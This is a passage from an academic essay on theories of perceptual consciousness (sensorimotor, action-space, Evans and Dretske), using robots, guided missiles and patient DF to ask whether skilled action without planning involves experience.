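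The note's rule is consistent and includes one principle, that a system with no planning has no awareness. But under this rule, O'Regan and Noë must accept the conclusion that Clark and Toribio found absurd. If visual experience is just this kind of awareness, then the table-tennis robot that compares strokes has some visual experience, however faint. Saying that the robot lacks the kind of consciousness usually attributed to animals doesn't avoid this, because Clark and Toribio objected to attributing even a modest amount to it. O'Regan and Noë could say instead that a small degree of awareness brings no experience, but then they would still have to specify how much awareness experience requires.

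An appeal to degrees can be legitimate, because many real differences have no sharp boundary. The robot may seem to feel nothing only because people's intuitions are poor at detecting small amounts of experience. But Clark and Toribio asked why meeting these conditions should produce any experience, and adding more planning doesn't answer that. To answer it, O'Regan and Noë need their further claim that a description of what the perceiver can do leaves out nothing about experience.

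### Block's laptop

Ned Block attacks that claim in another commentary. He reads the theory as a form of behaviourism, the view that what a system does in response to its inputs determines what mental states it has. If certain relations between sensory input and movement constitute experience, any two systems that share those relations should have the same experience.

Block asks us to imagine someone with very simple sensorimotor relations: one of the legally blind people from his reply to Dennett, who is also so paralysed that she can do little more than blink. Suppose, for illustration, that she can tell apart four shades of light and dark. With her eyes open the input is any one of the four, and when she closes them it is always the darkest. That is nearly the whole list of her visual contingencies, and Block says that we could program such a list into an ordinary laptop. She has visual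 experience. To get an idea of it, he suggests putting half a ping-pong ball over each eye, and he finds the result as vivid as ordinary seeing, though it contains much less information. He thinks the laptop plainly has no visual experience.

O'Regan and Noë deny that their theory implies that the laptop is conscious. A stored list of contingencies isn't practical mastery of them, and it is hard to see how a machine without a body could be familiar with the effects of moving one. The patient also has other senses, so she can feel the heat of a glowing object as it comes closer. The laptop also can't think or pay attention. They believe it would probably be conscious if it had understanding and a body that worked somewhat like ours.

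The first two points explain little of why people doubt that the laptop can see. An engineer could connect it to a light sensor and a shutter, giving it as much of a visual body as the patient is using, and add a thermometer to detect the heat. Most people would be no more inclined to think that it could see. The main reason must therefore be that it lacks thought and attention, which brings the theory back to its access condition.

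O'Regan and Noë have a better answer to the charge of behaviourism. Someone who has just put on goggles that reverse the visual scene and someone who has adapted to them change their sensory input in the same way when they move. O'Regan and Noë say that their experiences differ because only the second person has mastered the new contingencies. The theory therefore doesn't equate experience with the contingencies. But this concedes part of Block's point, since the difference between the two people must lie in what happens between input and output. O'Regan and Noë say that the difference is skill, and Block says that the same skill could exist with or without experience. His case against the laptop rests on the conviction that it obviously feels nothing, which is reasonable for a laptop with a short list in its memory but much less secure for one that can think.

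Clark and Toribio's second worry was how closely a machine would have to resemble us. They asked whether the world would look different to a creature whose eyes jumped from point to point slightly faster than ours, so that some of its contingencies differed too. O'Regan and Noë answer that it depends on the level of detail. They cite devices that convert a camera's image into vibrations on a blind person's skin. These share enough of the broad laws of vision to count as a kind of seeing, though bodily differences will still affect the experience somewhat. What the body or brain is made of doesn't matter in itself. A robot with cameras could therefore see much as we do, though it would need a body like ours to have exactly our experiences.

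### Bodiliness and grabbiness

Even if a robot can think about what its camera detects, we might ask why its state should feel like seeing and not just like knowing. O'Regan and Noë approach this question by comparing a book in front of you with a book that you know is in the next room. If you blink, lean over or move your eyes, your sensory input from the first book changes at once, while your relation to the second stays the same. They call this dependence of sensory input on your body's movements bodiliness. If a mouse suddenly nudges the first book, the movement will catch your attention and your eyes will flick towards it, which won't happen if a mouse nudges the book next door. They call this capacity to draw your attention grabbiness.

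O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'*, rename bodiliness "corporality" and grabbiness "alerting capacity", and argue that someone with an oscilloscope or a voltmeter could measure both. Corporality is how much sensory input changes when the body moves. Alerting capacity shows in how strongly a sudden change makes an animal turn towards it. You will notice immediately if your grandmother's glasses vanish while you are looking at her, but if a small brain event erases your memory of them, you won't find out until you try to recall them.

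O'Regan and colleagues expect a state to have more sensory feel the more corporality and alerting capacity it has. Seeing red has a great deal of both. Driving a Porsche has less corporality, because only a few movements, such as pressing the accelerator, affect how the car behaves. Being rich has very little corporality, since you have to go to the bank to make the money appear, and no alerting capacity, since a stock market crash doesn't automatically get your attention. This order matches how people talk about these states, but the researchers chose the examples themselves, and the examples are informal.

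Pain is a harder case. The psychologist Veijo Virsu and the neuroscientist Simo Vanni raised it in their commentary on the original article, along with the patterns that people see during migraines. A toothache has more feel than most experiences and it grabs attention, but it may stay much the same however you move.

Dreams are also difficult for the theory, because a dreamer has vivid experiences with almost no sensory input for movement to change. O'Regan and colleagues reply that the dreamer implicitly, and wrongly, expects input to change as usual if he moves. That may be right, but it changes the proposal. If an expectation is enough for feel, then the change in the sensory signal doesn't produce it. A voltmeter on the optic nerve would measure only what normally accompanies feel, and measuring expectations would require another method.

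We can't tell whether a machine is conscious from its bodiliness or grabbiness. The missile's camera image changes with every turn, so it has plenty of bodiliness. An engineer could give it grabbiness by adding a detector that swings the camera towards any sudden flash. O'Regan and Noë don't have to call this missile conscious, because it still can't use what it registers for thought or planning. Bodiliness and grabbiness are better understood as a proposal about what makes some of a conscious creature's states sensory.

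O'Regan and Noë say that visual experience has a distinctively visual character, is forcibly present, seems ongoing, and is hard to put into words, and they try to explain each feature. They say the experience seems ongoing, for example, because information is available whenever we check. O'Regan and his colleagues later compared this to a refrigerator light, which seems to be on all the time because it is on whenever someone opens the door. If experience consists of just these four features, explaining them explains why it occurs. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Clark and Toribio could accept all four explanations and still wonder whether a robot with the corresponding abilities would feel anything.

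The theory is better supported when it explains why experiences differ. Silverman (2017), in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*, separates the comparative problem of why an experience has one quality rather than another from the absolute problem of why it has any quality at all. O'Regan and other researchers found that the colour categories most widespread among the world's languages correspond to surfaces whose sensorimotor laws are easiest to describe. This is some evidence on the comparative problem, because it suggests a connection between such laws and how people classify colours. It does not address the absolute problem, since a robot could sort surfaces by the same laws whether or not it felt anything.

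### What a feeling robot would need

O'Regan came to treat the two problems separately in his work on robots. In *How to Build Consciousness into a Robot* (2006), he argues that we can already envisage building access consciousness into a machine, because it is a cognitive capacity that shows itself in behaviour. "Raw feel" is harder, partly because nobody is clear about what the term means. He breaks it down into three properties: feels differ from one another, their differences have a structure, and they have sensory presence. The sensorimotor laws are meant to account for all three.

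By the time of his 2011 book, O'Regan accepted that sensorimotor mastery could not solve the absolute problem. According to Silverman, he returned to the absent-minded driver and argued that she lacks the cognitive access that someone aware of the road has. This access requires the perceiver to be poised to use her mastery in judging, reasoning, planning and communicating. She must also have a psychological self, because conscious thoughts and sensations always belong to someone.

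A feeling robot would therefore need a body whose movements affect its senses, mastery of those effects, the ability to think and communicate about what it perceives, and some kind of self. The last requirement is the least clear. Silverman asks why a driver who is ready to think about the red car ahead should also have to be ready to think "I see a red car". Being ready to think about the car seems enough to show that she isn't looking at it absent-mindedly. If Silverman is right, a robot wouldn't need thoughts about its own mental states to see. It might still need a self in some less demanding sense, if thinking or perceiving requires one.

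Silverman also tries to explain what the readiness to think and communicate is. A chess computer doesn't understand its moves just because it announces them. Drawing on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, he suggests that real language belongs to a community whose members learn arbitrary signals, coordinate their actions with them, and gradually change the signals' meanings through use. Thought would then be a shortened, private form of this activity. This gives a definite test, which the 2001 reply to Clark and Toribio lacked. A table-tennis robot that had never taken part in such a community would fail it, however well it played. But the test may be too demanding. If thought depends on language, and conscious perception depends on thought or communication, it is hard to explain how a dog could see anything consciously.

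### Hurley's objection to the sandwich

All these versions of the theory start with a sensorimotor system that isn't conscious and add thought to it. In *Enactivism and the Unity of Perception and Action*, Gangopadhyay and Kiverstein (2008) think this is the wrong way to construct a perceiver. They draw on the philosopher Susan Hurley, who criticised what she called the "sandwich" conception of the mind, in which perception supplies input, action produces output, and cognition is the filling between them.

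Hurley held that perception and action depend on each other at two levels. At the level of mechanisms, sensory input and movement affect each other in continuous loops through the brain, the body and the environment. What a person perceives therefore depends on the relations between input and movement rather than on input alone, and what she intends depends on more than her motor output. At the level of the whole person, she keeps track of how her experience depends on what she does. If she turns her head to the left, a chair in front of her moves to the right in her visual field, as she expects. Keeping track of this helps her distinguish her own movements from events in the world, and Hurley considered it already a basic form of self-consciousness.

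Gangopadhyay and Kiverstein argue that O'Regan and Noë bring back the sandwich model. In their theory a sensorimotor process can run at the edge of the system, as it does in the missile, and becomes experience only when something connects it to central capacities for thought. Noë softens this division in a later book (2004), where he credits a bacterium that swims towards light with a kind of sensorimotor "knowledge" and says that cognitive complexity grows with the range of an organism's sensorimotor behaviour. But he still describes some people who gain their sight after cataract surgery as having visual sensations they can't integrate with movement and thought. Gangopadhyay and Kiverstein suggest instead that these patients' experience lacks form because their sensorimotor loops aren't working properly. One such patient stared blankly without focusing when the surgeon removed his bandages,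 and another made few searching eye movements.

They also appeal to research on normal eye movements. People look at whatever matters for their current task, and attention appears to shift to a new place before the eyes do. Eye movement is therefore already part of a person's thinking, rather than a mere mechanical process that delivers pictures to the mind. This is good evidence about people, and it suggests that we shouldn't expect a human being to contain a complete guided missile system with a planner attached. That applies even to the distracted driver, whose eyes go where driving requires.

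Engineers can build sensorimotor loops that have no connection with thought, such as the guided missile's, so thought and sensorimotor control are not inseparable in every system. Gangopadhyay and Kiverstein admit in a footnote that they too need some distinction between sensitivity and awareness to avoid counting the missile as conscious. They object only to how O'Regan and Noë draw it.

Hurley distinguishes cognitive access, which lets a creature form beliefs about its own experience, from intentional access, which lets it form appropriate intentions based on what it experiences. Intentional access doesn't require concepts, so an animal without language could have it. Noë asks for more, because he thinks a perceiver must be able to draw conclusions from what she sees, though not necessarily by explicit deliberation. Gangopadhyay and Kiverstein leave the disagreement open. The missile fails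 both tests, since it forms no intentions and draws no conclusions. The table-tennis robot has a better chance of passing Hurley's test, if the score and the ball's position are its reasons for playing a gentle shot and not merely causes of the shot.

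## The argument that conscious perception must serve planning or reasons

A number of philosophers hold that to perceive something consciously is to have it available when you decide what to do. If they are right, no amount of skill at steering or hitting a ball makes a machine conscious of anything unless the machine also has choices to make. Their views support a short argument:

1. Conscious perception makes information available to the subject for deciding what to do.
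2. A wired response does not make the information that drives it available for deciding anything.
3. So a wired response is not conscious perception.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that conscious perception always makes information available in this way. If it only tends to do so, wired responses could be exceptions.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but applying it to people takes care. Bright light narrows your pupils by reflex, and you also see the light. The argument shows at most that the reflex isn't your seeing. It leaves open what else your brain does with the light, whereas the robot with crossed wires does nothing else with it. A response also isn't wired just because it is fast. Shepherd and Mylopoulos point out in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency* that skilled people deliberately train reflex-like habits and then use them flexibly.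 The same reach can be intentional in its target and automatic in its force and path. A tennis player may return a serve too quickly to think about it, but if her plan for the match affects where she sends the ball, her response isn't wired.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 1, which philosophers have stated in at least four ways.

### Evans: input to a thinker

The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the most demanding version in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). As Bermúdez and Macpherson explain in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* (1998), he began with states that carry information without being conscious. The sound at a rat's ears varies with the direction it comes from. Evans thought this input gives the rat information about space only if it also helps steer the rat's behaviour, for example by making it swim towards the sound. The rat needs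 no concepts for this, and Evans believed evolution could produce such useful links between input and behaviour long before it produced any conscious subject.

To be a conscious experience, the input must also feed "a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system", so that the subject's thoughts and plans depend on it. Only then, he says, does the person receive the information, rather than just some part of the brain. His example is blindsight, where visual input affects what patients guess but not what they decide to do.

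Applying concepts, in Evans's sense, means meeting a demanding standard that philosophers call the generality constraint. Someone who can think that an apple is edible, and can also think about a stone, must be able to think that the stone is edible, if only to reject the idea. An animal that recognises fruit as food but can't consider whether anything else is edible doesn't meet this standard.

### Dretske: reasons, not just causes

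In *Perception without awareness* (2006), the philosopher Fred Dretske ties awareness to reasons instead of concepts. He first sets out a test for perceiving something at all, consciously or not. Someone allergic to ragweed sneezes near it, so her body must carry information about it, but she doesn't perceive the ragweed by sneezing. Dretske therefore requires that the information come through a recognised sense organ and be available for guiding action. For her to be aware of the thing as well, the information must be available to her "as a reason (justification) for doing what she wants (chooses, decides) to do".

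The philosopher Stephen Butterfill illustrates the difference in his lecture notes, *Mind and Reality Lecture 07*. In his example, an experimenter asks you to point at a light when it comes on, or to guess if you don't see it. The equipment is faulty, so two lights come on, and you see only the one that shouldn't have. If you point at it, you get the experimenter's task wrong, but you still do what you meant to do, which was to point at the light you saw. If you had seen nothing and your finger had landed on the same light, you would have guessed wrong. Seeing the light made it your target, which an unconscious influence on your hand would not have done.

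Dretske's test doesn't rely on people's reports of what they saw, which is a practical advantage. Butterfill thinks an experiment by Debner and Jacoby (1994) suits the test very well. They briefly showed people a word such as "table" and then asked them to complete the stem "tab" to make a different word. Someone who can use what she saw as a reason will avoid "table" and give a word such as "taboo", but an unconscious influence will make people more likely to say "table". When participants also had to add two numbers shown beside the word, they became worse at avoiding it, although its unconscious influence was just as strong.

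Sandberg and colleagues (2014) later found that people failed to avoid the word almost as often when they reported a weak glimpse as when they reported no experience. The researchers took this to show that some of the supposedly unconscious influence involves faint experience. Butterfill answers that, by Dretske's criterion, a glimpse too vague to tell someone what she saw doesn't show that she was aware of the word. We can accept this without denying that she experienced something. She may have been aware of a flicker, which gives her a reason to say "something flashed" but no reason to avoid "table". Researchers using the test therefore have to specify what the person is supposed to be aware of, or they will miss experiences that are real but not very informative.

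### Clark: choosing the action

Andy Clark, who helped devise the table-tennis robot, proposed in 2001 that experience is for choosing actions, not for their fine control, and he restated the proposal in *Is Seeing All It Seems?* (2002). On his view, conscious vision presents the world in a form suited to choosing actions by reasoning and memory. You use it to pick out the red cup on the left and decide whether to grip it for drinking or for throwing, while unconscious processes work out how to move your fingers. Clark largely rejects the common assumption that the details of what we consciously see guide our movements from moment to moment, partly because of evidence that the brain uses somewhat separate visual pathways for choosing actions and for carrying them out.

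Clark compares this to a person operating a distant robot. She tells it which rock to fetch, and it uses its own sensors to reach and grip the rock. She has to know that it can grip gently or hard and that it can't fly, but not how its camera image shifts when it turns. A guided missile is like the robot without the operator. It may have excellent control, but it never chooses between targets or between kinds of action.

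This is a good reason not to treat skilled movement as a sign of experience. It is a weaker reason to accept premise 1, because the evidence comes from people, who have both kinds of process. Even if experience accompanies choosing in people, it could accompany something else in an animal that doesn't choose. Clark also says he is trying to explain why experiences seem the way they do, not why they seem like anything at all.

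### Knowing what you can do

Ward, Roberts and Clark, in *Knowing What We Can Do*, make the bolder claim that visual experience is a kind of practical knowledge. When you see a glass of beer, you know that you could raise it, raise it to a certain mark, or pick it up with a fancy grip. These possibilities are part of your "action space", the range of things you could do in pursuit of your goals, whatever muscle movements you used. Visually experiencing the glass is knowing, without having to work it out, which of these actions your view of it enables you to perform.

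O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory explains seeing by what a perceiver knows about how her movements affect her senses. Ward, Roberts and Clark reverse this and explain seeing by her knowledge of how her senses affect what she can do. They support the change with an experiment in which the psychologist Ivo Kohler had people wear goggles with lenses tinted blue on the left half and yellow on the right. At first a white wall looked blue when the wearer glanced left, yellow when she glanced right, and half of each when she looked straight at it. After several weeks the whole wall looked white again, and she named and sorted colours as she had before.

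To explain this, we need something that was the same before the goggles and after adaptation, but different in between. The relation between eye movements and the light reaching the eye doesn't change back, because after adaptation a glance to the left still makes the light bluer. The relation between eye movements and colour experience does change back, but that is what we are trying to explain. Susan Hurley and Noë appeal to a deeper pattern that the goggles disguise and the wearer gradually rediscovers. Ward, Roberts and Clark object that it is unclear what this pattern is if we must describe it in terms of sensation and movement.

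Their own candidate is the wearer's readiness to sort, compare and keep track of things by colour. Before she puts on the goggles, she is ready to treat the two halves of the wall alike. When she first wears the goggles, she is inclined to group one half with blue things and the other with yellow things. After she adapts, she is ready to treat the two halves alike again.

This matches the changes in her experience, but it doesn't show which explains the other. Perhaps she groups the two halves together because both look white. She could also learn on the first day to tell herself that the wall looks blue only because she is glancing left, and sort it correctly while the tint remained. Ward, Roberts and Clark could reply that this isn't the direct knowledge they have in mind, since she has to work it out. That is fair, but the reply depends heavily on what "direct" means. They explain it as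 sensory information feeding into a person's goals and plans automatically, without a prompt from someone else. Everyone who wore the goggles could plan, so the experiment can't show whether a creature that can't plan has experiences.

Ward, Roberts and Clark discuss sleepwalkers, who can find their way around, do housework, and sometimes even drive. A sleepwalker wiping a kitchen counter may not notice that it is already clean, that a long-lost ring is lying on it, or that a worried relative is talking to her. Her perception serves one goal and hardly affects her other goals. Ward, Roberts and Clark conclude that she has an intermediate amount of experience, in proportion to how far her perception can inform her goals and plans. They place her between a waking person and the "machines and simple systems" whose responses are fixed and unthinking. On this view, the robot with crossed wires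 would have no visual experience, because it has no plans for its perception to inform.

### Concepts or only goals

Evans's version requires concepts. The action-space theory requires only that what a creature perceives can change what it does in light of its goals. Ward, Roberts and Clark say the creature needn't have language, be able to reflect, or satisfy the generality constraint. Clark's selection view seems to require something in between. The perceiver must recognise a thing as one of a kind and draw on memories of such things, though Clark doubts that these memories are anything like sentences.

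Dretske's version can be read in two ways. A thirsty dog that sees its bowl has a reason to go to it, in the sense that going there will get it what it wants. If having a reason also means being able to recognise it as a good one, the dog may not have one. Bermúdez and Macpherson argue that creatures without language can't tell justified inferences from unjustified ones, because they can't give justifications for anything. Together, this view and the stricter reading of Dretske imply that no dog is aware of its bowl.

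The robots with a fixed reflex, a tuned controller or a learned response fail all four versions, since they have nothing to decide. The versions give different results for the robot that heads for its charger when its battery is low and for the cool patch of floor when its motors are hot. It fails Evans's test, because it can't apply its information about the charger to anything else. It arguably passes the action-space test to a small degree, if a low battery gives it a goal and isn't just another sensor reading. The planning robot might pass even Evans's test, if it can combine any place on its map with any task.

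### Infants and animals

Evans's condition seems to exclude most or all animals, and children too young to have concepts. Bermúdez and Macpherson think he has little to support this. Blindsight suggests that some visual information isn't experienced, and that this is why it doesn't reach the patient's reasoning. Evans needs the opposite explanation, that the information isn't experienced because it doesn't reach reasoning. Even if he were right about these patients, it wouldn't follow that a creature with no conceptual reasoning has no experience. Bermúdez and Macpherson also mention that psychologists have produced blindsight in animals by removing part of the visual cortex. If we can tell these animals from healthy ones, we shouldn't think of healthy animals as having blindsight.

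Evans also appealed to intuition, saying that our ordinary idea of a subject of experience requires it to have thoughts. Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that this supports his view only if all thought is conceptual. Animals and infants appear to use what they perceive to work out how to get what they want, and this kind of thinking may not need concepts.

Defenders of premise 1 can therefore require goals without requiring concepts. Roberts (2007), in *Action and Experience*, wants a condition that at least some animals and young children can meet, but that doesn't count every information processor as conscious, and the action-space theory offers one. A rat that stops pressing a lever once it no longer wants the food is adjusting its behaviour to its goals, whether or not it can think general thoughts about levers.

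The condition can be made too weak. Bermúdez and Macpherson suggest that information becomes experience when perception presents it in a form that can help start and control action. Taken literally, this might include the robot with crossed wires, since its light reading starts and controls its movement. They acknowledge that guiding complex behaviour may not be enough, because sleepwalkers do that too. They suggest that a full account would also consider how perceptual states fit together over time to form a point of view.

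Suppose that reflexes alone controlled where a newborn baby looked and what she did in response. Even with a condition that mentions only goals, the action-space theory would imply that she saw nothing consciously, however alert she seemed. Some people will accept that, and others will take it as a reason to reject premise 1. The blindsight and coloured-goggles cases can't settle the matter, because all the people involved could plan.

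### What experience is for

Another objection is that premise 1 is about what experience is for, not what it is. A knife is for cutting, but a knife too blunt to cut anything is still a knife. Likewise, experience might help us decide what to do and still occur in a creature that decides nothing.

Some defences of the link between experience and reasons invite this objection. In *Mind and Reality Lecture 07*, Butterfill describes enabling people to act for reasons as a function of perceptual awareness, which suggests that the awareness and the ability are distinct. On Robert Van Gulick's account, which Bermúdez and Macpherson discuss, experience is so useful because it presents things as familiar objects in a single space, so people can easily connect what they see with what they know. His account uses experience to explain why information is available, but it doesn't follow that experience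 can't occur without that availability.

A similar problem affects Dretske's appeal to justification. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* argues that experience justifies both beliefs about the world and the belief that one has this justification, and that unconscious information in blindsight can't do both. If only experience can provide this kind of justification, Dretske's test is correct, but we can't use it to find out whether a robot has experience. We would first have to know whether the robot has experience to know whether its information provides that justification.

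Ward, Roberts and Clark avoid the objection by denying that experience is anything beyond the practical knowledge they describe. They test this against Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what red looks like, and many philosophers have concluded that experience has a property her science left out. Ward, Roberts and Clark say that Mary has come to represent the rose in a new way. She now grasps directly that she can sort it, track it and compare it with other things by its colour, and she can do so without her experience having any further property.

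This reply shows that a defender of the action-space theory can consistently explain why Mary says she has learned something, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. In an exchange with Clark, Naomi Eilan argues that perceptual consciousness relates perceivers to the things they perceive, and that links with action therefore can't account for everything about what an experience is like. Premise 1 follows if Ward, Roberts and Clark are right about what experience is, but otherwise it needs another defence.

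### Idle experience

We also see and hear a great deal that we don't use. Someone lying on the grass watching clouds has nothing to decide. Ward, Roberts and Clark reply that even a disinterested onlooker is ready to respond if something she sees turns out to matter to her. They also count comparing, grouping and tracking things as actions. Their account requires only that the cloud watcher be able to do such things, like tell that one cloud is darker than another or follow the one that looks like a boat, even if she isn't doing them at the time.

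This kind of readiness even covers things that people don't notice. In *What We See*, Dretske asks the reader to glance for a second or two at thirteen grey balls. You probably won't count them, and you might not notice any difference if there were twelve. But if one were black, you would spot it immediately, so Dretske concludes that you saw all of them. The colour of each ball was available to you, although you didn't think about any of them individually.

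Illusions are a little harder to explain. If you look at a grid of white lines between black squares, you see grey dots where the lines cross. You may know that there are no dots, so you have no plans for them. Ward, Roberts and Clark say that you still implicitly take yourself to be able to locate the dots and tell their shade from that of the lines, even though you explicitly judge that there is nothing there. Dretske's definition doesn't cover this case as it stands, because it describes awareness of a thing that someone perceives, and there are no dots to perceive.

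Clark (2006), in *That lonesome whistle*, considers a child who hears the long wail of a steam locomotive for the first time. Near the end, the wail sounds to her as if it has lasted a long time. The sensorimotor theory has difficulty explaining this, because she has no earlier experience of steam whistles to guide her expectations, and no movement could bring back the part of the sound that has passed. Clark suggests that her experience might instead consist partly in her readiness to match the wail with other long sounds, or to imitate it.

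That is plausible for a whistle but less so for a toothache. Clark lists toothache among the experiences that expectations about movement don't seem to explain. You can recognise a toothache and tell it from a headache, but these abilities seem to have little to do with why it hurts. The action-space theory is a theory of vision, so it doesn't have to explain pain. But using premise 1 to show that a simple system feels nothing at all requires a further argument about pain.

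### A planner that feels nothing

Clark's robot is a problem for the theory he later helped to develop. In *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, he adds that the robot has a modest planning system that works out paths for its paddle, and that it learns to use simpler visual cues with practice. He still thinks it fairly obvious that the robot has no experience, and he warns against giving up such judgements too early, since we need them to identify what a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain.

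A robot that plans without experience wouldn't refute the numbered argument. Premise 1 says that conscious perception requires information to be available for decisions, but it allows information to be available without being conscious. So the robot wouldn't refute Evans's condition, at least as a necessary condition. But Ward, Roberts and Clark say that practical knowledge of an action space is sufficient for experience, so a robot that had this knowledge and felt nothing would refute their theory.

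It would also weaken the case for premise 1. If planning can occur without feeling, feeling depends at least partly on something else. We would need to know what that is before we could be confident that no wired system has it.

Ward, Roberts and Clark answer by developing an argument that Clark published in 2000. It concerns a creature that can identify objects by sight, smell or touch, and that knows directly which sense it is using but can't say what makes the senses different. If asked to compare seeing an object's size with feeling it, the creature could say only that the two seem different. Clark thinks that such a creature must have experience. David Chalmers objected that this explains only why the creature would say, or judge, that it has experiences. The reply is again that there is nothing more to explain beyond those judgements, which won't convince anyone who was unconvinced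 by their treatment of Mary.

Ward, Roberts and Clark explain this direct knowledge of one's own abilities as the ability to automatically match possible actions to one's goals. A table-tennis robot that compares several strokes and picks the one that suits the score can do this, within a very small range. Since they also say that experience comes in degrees, they seem committed to attributing a little visual experience to such a robot, which Clark had refused to do in 2002.

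## Human vision that guides action without reported seeing

People can tell us what they experience, so they are the best test of whether the senses can guide movement without experience. Suppose a woman picks up a block neatly but can't say how wide it is. Her brain has used the block's width to shape her grip, yet she can't use the same information to answer a question. It is harder to show that she didn't experience the width, because people sometimes deny seeing things they saw faintly.

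### Two visual streams

After visual signals reach the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, they spread forward along two main routes. The ventral stream leads to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream leads to the back of the parietal lobe. In an influential 1982 proposal, the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. Ten years later, the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed instead that the ventral stream serves perception and the dorsal stream serves action. On their account, the ventral stream lets you recognise a coffee cup and decide to lift it by the handle, while the dorsal stream uses the cup's size and its position relative to your hand to set how far you reach and how wide you open your fingers.

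Milner and Goodale also hold that what you consciously see depends on the ventral stream alone. They wrote in 2008 that the information that steers your hand "can never be experienced". In *Conscious Vision in Action*, Briscoe and Schwenkler (2015) liken the dorsal stream, on this view, to a heat-seeking missile whose operator only chooses the target. If the comparison is right, every sighted person has a system that guides movement without experience.

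### Patient DF

The most famous evidence comes from a woman known as DF. In 1988, aged 34, she nearly died from carbon monoxide poisoning while taking a shower. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, describe how she came out of her coma unable to recognise common objects, or even her husband, by sight. She could still see colours and textures, but not shapes. Brain scans later showed damage to the ventral stream on both sides of her brain, in an area involved in recognising objects.

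Milner and his colleagues tested DF with an upright disc that had a large slot in it, which they set at random angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that her descriptions of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position. In another test, she held a plaque and tried to match the slot's angle without moving her arm forward, but she couldn't, though she posted the same plaque through the slot accurately.

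DF's grip shows the same contrast. The experimenters used rectangular blocks that differed in width and length but had the same surface area, texture, mass and colour, so she couldn't use those features to tell them apart. Her estimates were at chance when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, but when she reached for the block, her hand opened wider for a wider block before she touched it. Patients with damage to the dorsal stream tend to have the opposite problem, optic ataxia. They recognise an object but may miss it by a few centimetres when they reach for it.

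Caution about saying "I see it" can't easily explain DF's results. She was trying to show the width with her fingers, not answering yes or no, and even a faint impression of the width, if she could use it, should have made her estimates better than chance. Someone who separates experience from access could still say that she experiences the width but can't use that experience to estimate it. Nothing rules this out, but her accurate grip is evidence for it only if we already think that such a grip requires experience.

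Later studies have weakened this contrast. DF also has damage to her dorsal stream on both sides of the brain, and she points inaccurately at targets in her peripheral vision. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new control participants. Her grip scaling for rectangular blocks was within their range, but she was slightly worse at posting the card and chose less suitable points for gripping pebble-like shapes. When Whitwell and colleagues compared results across several studies, they found a modest deficit in her grip scaling too. They stress that the gap between her grasping and her estimates is still far larger than in healthy people. That seems right, but the gap would be stronger evidence for two separate systems if her grasping were unimpaired. Much of the evidence also comes from DF alone. According to *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, more than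 45 published studies have compared her perception with her visual control of movement.

DF can also use the width only for a short time. If experimenters show her a block, take it away, and two seconds later ask her to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer reflects its width. Healthy people's grip still does after 30 seconds. DF's hand opens wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, so she has no general trouble with memory or pretending. The width of the block therefore seems to be available for little except immediate grasping. That comes close to a wired response, although DF decides whether to reach.

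Thomas Schenk tested whether touch was helping DF. He used a mirror to make a block appear where there was none, so that her fingers closed on nothing. Her grip no longer scaled with the block's size. He concluded that her vision of shape was too poor to guide her hand by itself, and that she normally corrected it using what she had felt on earlier trials. Whitwell and colleagues reply that people who reach for something they can't touch are only pretending to grasp it, and that DF is bad at pretending. Healthy participants' grips in this task also resemble their estimates of width more than they resemble their normal grasps. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* likewise reports that grasps become more like pantomime when touch is missing. The reply is plausible, but it narrows the claim about DF, because vision would then guide her hand without helping her judgement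 only in tasks that end with her hand touching something.

### Does conscious vision help to control movement?

Briscoe and Schwenkler accept that unconscious information guides some movements, but they think that conscious vision guides others. The philosopher Morgan Wallhagen has suggested that a visual state helps to control a movement if it supplies the information, such as how far to reach or how to turn the hand, that the motor system uses to produce the movement. By this definition, a conscious experience must help to set the details of the movement, not just the choice to pick up a hammer by its handle.

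Some movements start too soon for this. In an experiment by Umberto Castiello and colleagues, people reached for whichever of three upright rods lit up and called out when they saw the light. Sometimes the light jumped to another rod after they had started moving. Their hands changed course before they called out, and some of them were surprised to find themselves already lifting the second rod as they spoke. (Speaking may be slower than seeing, so the delay doesn't show exactly when they became aware of the change.)

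Briscoe and Schwenkler think that conscious vision matters more when a task is unfamiliar or complicated, and they cite an experiment with DF as support. Chris Dijkerman and colleagues asked her to pick up disks by putting her fingers through holes in them. With three holes of the same colour, her grip was no wider when the thumb and forefinger holes were 81 millimetres apart than when they were 41 millimetres apart. She also didn't turn her hand to match the tilt of the disk. She put a finger in the wrong hole on 56% of trials, or 34% when the holes had different colours, whereas healthy participants never did.

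Dijkerman and colleagues explain this by saying that DF's dorsal stream locates things only relative to her own body, while the task required her to know where the holes were relative to each other. Briscoe and Schwenkler find this convincing for the choice of hole but not for the width of her grip, because spacing your fingers correctly only requires knowing where each hole is relative to the finger that will go into it. They conclude that she lacked conscious information about shape that healthy people use to set the details of difficult movements.

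There is a good case that the ventral stream contributes to such movements. The case for experience is weaker, because DF's brain damage removed both her experience of shape and much of her visual processing. Perhaps the processing guides the hand in healthy people while the experience merely accompanies it. To separate the two, researchers would need a patient who had kept the same shape information in the ventral stream but lost the experience.

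### Grasping within a size illusion

Visual illusions allow a similar test in healthy people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it and larger when smaller ones do. In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale built two such displays side by side, using thin disks that people could pick up. Participants took the left central disk if the two central disks looked the same size, and the right one if they looked different. Their choices showed that they saw the illusion. It changed their finger-and-thumb estimates of a disk's size by 2.5 millimetres, but changed the opening of their hands as they reached by only 1.6 millimetres.

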